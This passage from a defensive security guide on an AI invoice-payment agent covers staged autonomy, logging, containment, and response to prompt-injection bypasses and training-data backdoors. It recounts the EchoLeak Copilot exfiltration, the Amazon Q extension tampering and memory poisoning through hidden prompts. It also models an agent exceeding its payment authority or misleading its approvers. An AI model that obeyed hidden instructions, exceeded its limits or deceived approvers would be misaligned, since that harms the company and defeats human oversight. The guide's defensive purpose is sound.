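| 3 | Pay up to €500 without approval, and no more than €2,000 a day in total, to suppliers the company has paid before | Six months, and 1,000 such payments checked afterwards with none wrong | One payment to an unapproved account, or an unreviewed change to a prompt or plugin |
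| 4 | Pay up to €5,000 without approval, within the €20,000 daily limit | No further stage | The same events as in stage 3, or an expired risk acceptance |

Stages 1 to 4 never reach the most independent level in IMDA's framework, where people only observe and check the agent's actions afterwards. The finance director decides whether to move up a stage, and each move up takes months. One event is enough to move back, and anyone on the finance team can order it.

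The conditions count invoices as well as months because an agent that handles few invoices has few chances to make errors, and so could look reliable when it isn't. If all 1,000 payments checked in stage 3 are correct, the ordinary error rate is probably below 0.3%. This doesn't give the same assurance about attacks, because a fraudster could wait until the agent reaches stage 4. The team therefore has to repeat its attack tests before each move.

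Stage 2 is safer than stage 3 only if the approver pays attention, and it gives the approver far more work than the current rule, which covers only payments above €5,000. IMDA recommends tracking how often approvers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond. If the approver can't keep up, the company should employ a second one or send the agent back to stage 1. Moving the agent to stage 3 to reduce the workload would remove a control because it was failing.

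### How plans fail

#### Controls without owners

ASD's ACSC and its partners describe several agents that share the work of approving payments or updating records. When something goes wrong, the logs are scattered and nobody can tell which component or design choice caused the error. Responsibility can become just as unclear among people. For example, a plan might require someone to phone a supplier before changing its bank details, but name only "finance" as the owner. If the clerk who made the calls leaves and the next clerk assumes that the agent checks the new details, nobody phones the supplier, even though the plan still requires it.

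#### Catalogues as checklists

A team can tick every item in a catalogue and still leave the main weakness in place. If it used only OWASP's list for agents, for example, it might miss training-data poisoning. Ticking off the joint guidance's 100 or more recommendations could also mislead. A manager might tick "limit privileges" because the agent has its own login, even though that login lets it edit bank details. Each tick should refer to a row in the register and to a test that someone has run.

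#### Accepted risks that nobody revisits

In the agencies' procurement example, the organisation checks an agent's permissions only when first deploying it, and other agents later come to rely on its output. In another example, a customer-support agent keeps using permissions granted at start-up after an attacker has taken over one of its components.

A manager's acceptance of a risk can go out of date in the same way. Suppose the finance director accepts T4 when the daily limit is €20,000 and staff take three days to notice a fraud. The following December, someone raises the limit to €50,000 to clear a backlog. The worst loss rises from €60,000 to €150,000, an amount only the board may accept, but nobody reopens the entry because the agent hasn't changed. IMDA recommends a formal change-management process because small changes can have outsized effects.

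The company can guard against this by giving every acceptance an expiry date and recording the figures it depends on. If the limit changes or the date passes without a new signature, the acceptance lapses and the agent moves back a stage. The finance team then has more payments to approve by hand, so someone will soon ask for a decision.

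## Responding to an attack and revising the analysis

Under the governance plan, the invoice agent moves back a stage after one payment to an unapproved account, but someone has to notice the payment first. They then have to work out whether a guardrail bypass or a poisoned model caused it, because the two need different repairs. Both steps require records that the company began keeping before the attack.

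### What to log and watch

In September 2026, specialists at AWS and the SANS Institute published guidance on detecting and containing attacks on agents. Help Net Security reports that they advise storing every prompt, tool call and response where nobody can alter it. ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies also recommend logging memory use, changes to privileges, and the information each tool retrieved. The agencies advise giving agents no write access to the logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

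The invoice company also needs to record the hash of the model behind each run so it can tell which payments came from a suspect version. It should also keep the text the agent read. In June, Microsoft (2026) published an investigators' playbook that starts from metadata (who used the system, when, and which resources it opened). Metadata could show that the agent opened an invoice and then tried to edit the ledger, but not which sentence in the invoice led to the attempt.

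The company's supplier notes expire after 90 days. A note could therefore cause a bad payment almost three months after the email it came from, and a 30-day log would no longer contain that email. Longer logs hold more bank details and contract prices, so the company has to limit who can read them. In its advice on AI incident response, Microsoft recommends settling this conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident.

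The main signals to watch are:

| Signal | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| A forbidden tool call soon after the agent read outside text | A bypass through that text |
| A forbidden tool call that nothing in the context explains | A backdoor, or an ordinary model error |
| A tool call that doesn't match the agent's stated plan | Either a bypass or a backdoor |
| A sudden shift in the input classifier's scores | Someone is testing the classifier, or the incoming mail has changed |
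| Different behaviour just after a model update | A weaker or poisoned new version |
| Several suppliers complain about missing payments | The other signals failed |

None of these would reveal a backdoor whose trigger has not yet appeared.

### Thirty days of baseline data

To recognise odd behaviour, the company needs a baseline of what its agent normally does. The AWS and SANS specialists recommend starting with the riskiest agents and collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning any detection rules. Baselines for human users don't apply to agents. For example, older detection software can flag an AI coding tool as an attack when the tool runs many processes at once.

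Help Net Security warns that the riskiest agents keep running during those 30 days. The invoice company can avoid most of this risk by collecting the data in stage 2 of its release plan, when a person approves every payment.

A thirty-day baseline will include one month-end but perhaps no quarter-end, so the first batch of quarterly invoices may set off false alarms. If someone is already defrauding the company, the baseline will also include the fraud as normal behaviour. A clerk should check that month's payments against the original invoices before anyone relies on the data.

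AWS's *Agentic security* recommends "living baselines" that adapt as agents change. These should produce fewer false alarms, but a patient attacker could shift the agent's behaviour a little each week until fraud looked normal. The company therefore still needs fixed limits.

### Containment on four layers

When something does go wrong, the specialists advise acting on four layers at once:

- **Credentials:** revoke them and suspend open sessions.
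- **Network:** block outgoing traffic.
- **Tools:** disable them and freeze the agent's state.
- **Data:** restrict access and log in more detail.

Taking only one of these steps would leave a gap. For example, if the company only revoked the bank credential, the agent could still email contract prices to an outsider.

Revoking credentials also requires a complete list of them. In slides on preparing for AI incidents, AWS (2026) warns that AI systems create accounts and keys that never appear in responders' inventories. A team may then not know how to revoke a key or which part of the business will stop working without it. The invoice company can find out by revoking every credential on its test copy and timing the process.

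The guidance also recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm. An attempt to pay an account outside the ledger would be a good threshold for the invoice agent. An unusually long run could be harmless, so a person should check it before suspending the agent. An attacker might trip the breaker to stop payments at the end of the month, so clerks need a way to pay urgent invoices by hand.

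The specialists measure response speed in "attack surface minutes", the time a weakness stays exploitable before controls contain it. For the invoice agent, cutting detection time from three days to ten minutes would reduce the worst direct loss from €60,000 to €20,000. Detection faster than ten minutes might not reduce the loss further, because an attacker could use the whole daily limit within seconds.

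### Two response sequences

Microsoft advises putting one person in command and stopping the harm before investigating it. The steps then depend on the suspected cause:

| Step | After a guardrail bypass | After suspected training-data poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Revoke the agent's credentials | Withdraw the model, but keep a copy |
| 2 | Stop outside traffic | Return to a version trained before the suspect data |
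| 3 | Preserve the logs and a copy of the memory | Trace where the suspect data came from and which models used it |
| 4 | Clean the memory and any records the agent changed | Retrain without the data |
| 5 | Close the route | Retest |
| 6 | Retest | Keep watching, because the retest may not settle the matter |
| Likely time (illustrative) | Days | Weeks or months |

If the cause is unclear, the company should begin with the first three steps in the bypass column, because they also preserve the evidence and limit the damage a poisoned model can do.

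It can then replay the logged run on a test copy, using both the current model and an older one. Suppose the current model tries to misdirect the payment in 60 of 100 replays, and the older model in none. The invoice alone can't explain the difference, so the cause is probably in the newer weights. They might contain a backdoor, or they might just be worse at resisting hidden instructions. If both models misdirect the payment, the invoice is the more likely cause, but both could have inherited the same backdoor from the base model.

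#### Cleaning up after a bypass

Microsoft divides repairs into three stages. In the first hour, the team blocks known bad inputs and restricts access. Over the next 24 hours, it searches for related cases and extends the blocks. Then it fixes the source. For the invoice agent, this could mean blocking the sender, searching every email and note for the same account number, and finally removing the permission the attacker used. Microsoft warns against using a blocklist as the permanent repair, because attackers adapt.

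The team should copy the agent's memory before cleaning it, because cleaning destroys evidence. Restoring last night's backup won't remove a false note that is three weeks old. Since false claims can spread from one note to others, someone should check every note. Checking 200 notes at two minutes each would take just under seven hours.

Memory poisoning also happens outside research. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons to make assistants remember those companies as trusted sources. It found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. These figures don't measure how many assistants saved the instructions. The companies were trying to promote themselves, but a supplier could use the same method to gain an invoice agent's trust.

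ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest finding the route with Causal Analysis using System Theory, which looks for causes across the whole system. An investigator who looked only at the hostile email would blame the filter. An investigator who looked further might also find that the agent saved notes without recording their source and that nobody was responsible for reading them.

#### Why poisoning takes longer to resolve

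The team may not know when the poison was introduced, so it can't be sure which version predates it. If the contractor altered the traces (T3), the company can go back to the downloaded model, which wasn't trained on them. If the poison was in the publisher's data (T1 or T2), every version the company has may contain it.

Tracing is also uncertain. Microsoft notes that harmful behaviour can emerge from a combination of training data, fine-tuning, user context and retrieved text, and that an investigation may never isolate one defect. If the company finds 60 altered traces among its 5,000, it may have missed others, so it should discard all of the contractor's edits and retrain the downloaded model on the original records.

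The retest is the weakest step because a clean result is only weak evidence that no unknown trigger remains. An incident helps if the company can identify one trigger from its logs. Huang and colleagues put several backdoors into the same model and then trained it to ignore one known trigger. This cut the success rate to below 5% for 52 of the 60 other backdoors they checked, but the remaining 8 still worked at least 5% of the time. After a different removal test, they found traces of the original trigger inside a model that had stopped taking the harmful action. The company therefore might not be able to tell whether a repair has worked by looking inside the model.

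#### When only the developer can retrain

A company that can't retrain the model can still limit the damage:

- It can return to an older version, or switch to a model that doesn't derive from the same base.
- It can send the developer the model's hash, the logs and the replay results, and ask whether other customers have reported the same behaviour.
- It can limit the agent to drafting payments until the developer answers.
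- It can block the suspected trigger for the time being, although the model may have others.

The vendor of a rented model may already have retired the older version, so the company should try to secure access to that version in the contract. It should also set a deadline for the investigation. If nobody has found the cause after, say, two weeks, the company can abandon the model without waiting for proof.

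### Two documented incidents

#### Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025, researchers at the startup Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose a user's internal data without the user clicking on anything. According to Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, Copilot read hidden instructions in the email, retrieved sensitive data and concealed where the instructions had come from (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

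Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw, EchoLeak. It tried a repair in April but found further problems in May, so Aim waited until June to publish. Microsoft said its customers were unaffected, and the public vulnerability record at GCVE (2025) lists exploitation as "none". The researchers showed that a leak was possible, but there is no evidence that an attacker caused one.

The nearest row in the invoice company's register is T4, instructions hidden in an invoice. That row lists only payments as the impact, so the company would have to add data leaks. Gruss blames a design in which agents process trusted and untrusted data together. In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Willison (2025) blames the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out.

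Microsoft had tried to block such attacks at several points, according to Gruss. It lacked a control that reliably kept internal data from leaving once Copilot had read an outsider's text. The invoice company's rule that the agent may email only approved addresses would not be enough either, because data can also leave through a web link. The company's default denial has to cover every outgoing connection.

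The failed repair in April is a good reason to retest with new variants of an attack. Repeating only the original email could have made the first repair look complete.

#### The Amazon Q coding extension

In July 2025, an attacker added malicious code to an extension for Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces the attack to an access token with too many permissions. The attacker used the token to change the extension's public source code, and version 1.84.0 automatically included the change.

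Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* explains that the attacker's code was meant to call the coding agent, but a syntax error made the call fail. The code had already reached customers, but AWS says the error prevented any changes to their systems.

AWS revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and withdrew the bad version. It could not remove copies that customers had already installed, so it published the bad version's hash and told customers to update. A company with an accurate component list could have quickly found any copies it had.

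T6 would have covered this attack only in part, because it concerns altered tool descriptions. The invoice company should widen it to include a plugin's code. The missing controls were least privilege for the token and, it appears, an effective review between the change and the release. Checking the extension's hash would not have protected customers, because the malicious version was the official one. Waiting a few days before installing updates could have helped, but only if someone else had found the problem first.

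### What should reopen the analysis

An incident at another company can expose a gap before anyone attacks the invoice agent. Changes inside the company can also make old evidence useless. The team should agree on a list of triggers in advance (examples illustrative):

| Change | Example | What to reopen |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The publisher releases a successor | All eight rows |
| New tool | The agent can now book deliveries | The map, then T4, T5, T6 and T8 |
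| New data source | Suppliers submit invoices through a web portal | T4 and T5 |
| New permission or limit | The daily limit rises to €50,000 | Every row with a payment loss, and the risk acceptances |
| Relevant published attack | Researchers poison the memory software that the company uses | T5 |
| Incident elsewhere | An attacker tampers with another company's plugin | T6 |

New attacks appear too often for a small team to study them all, so the team can first check whether each attack's entry point and the capability it abuses are on the map. An attack that needs two agents to exchange messages can wait, because the invoice agent works alone.

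A repaired product can still have other flaws. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a later problem in software that supports the same coding assistant. Commands hidden in a malicious project could run automatically if a user opened and trusted the project. A customer who closed the 2025 incident after installing version 1.85.0 would have needed to reopen the analysis.

A company can check for unannounced changes to a rented model by running 20 stored invoices through a test copy every night and comparing the results. A sudden difference would be a reason to ask the vendor what changed, although a test this small would miss many changes.

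### Replacing the invoice agent's model

Suppose the company adopts the publisher's next model and fine-tunes it on the same 5,000 traces. It doesn't change the tools, permissions or guardrails. The register's evidence then divides as follows (all details illustrative):

| | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| T1: poisoned web text | None about the new model | The publisher's answers about its datasets and filters |
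| T2: a downloaded model with a backdoor | None about the new model | The hash check, the trigger search and the publisher's answers |
| T3: poisoned traces | The comparison with the original records, the reading of 290 traces and the scripted payment test | Any backdoor tests on the fine-tuned model |
| T4: instructions in an invoice | The engineer's attempts to get around the payment tool | The 300 runs with hostile emails |
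| T5: a poisoned supplier note | Checks that notes record their source and expire | Tests of whether the agent saves, recalls and acts on false notes |
| T6: an altered tool description | The review of the plugin and its description | Tests of how the model responds to an altered description |
| T7: a misleading approval summary | Checks that the screen shows the original invoice and the actual payment | The false requests, because the new model may write more convincing summaries |
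| T8: the agent exceeds its authority | The test of the rule on the total paid per invoice | The runs with an overdue €9,000 invoice and a Friday deadline |

The swap invalidates evidence about the model's behaviour but not evidence about files and ordinary software. Most of the evidence for T3 remains valid only if the hash of the trace files is unchanged. If the contractor has cleaned the files again, the company must repeat the comparison.

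The new model will also read the old one's supplier notes, so a clerk should check them before the change.

The old baseline also becomes much less useful, because the new model may call tools in a different order or write longer emails. The company needs another 30 days of data before it can trust its alarms, and the agent should not pay anyone without approval during that time. The new model should therefore start at stage 1, drafting payments for the same invoices that the old model is still handling. The company should keep the old weights even after the new model takes over, so that it can switch back.
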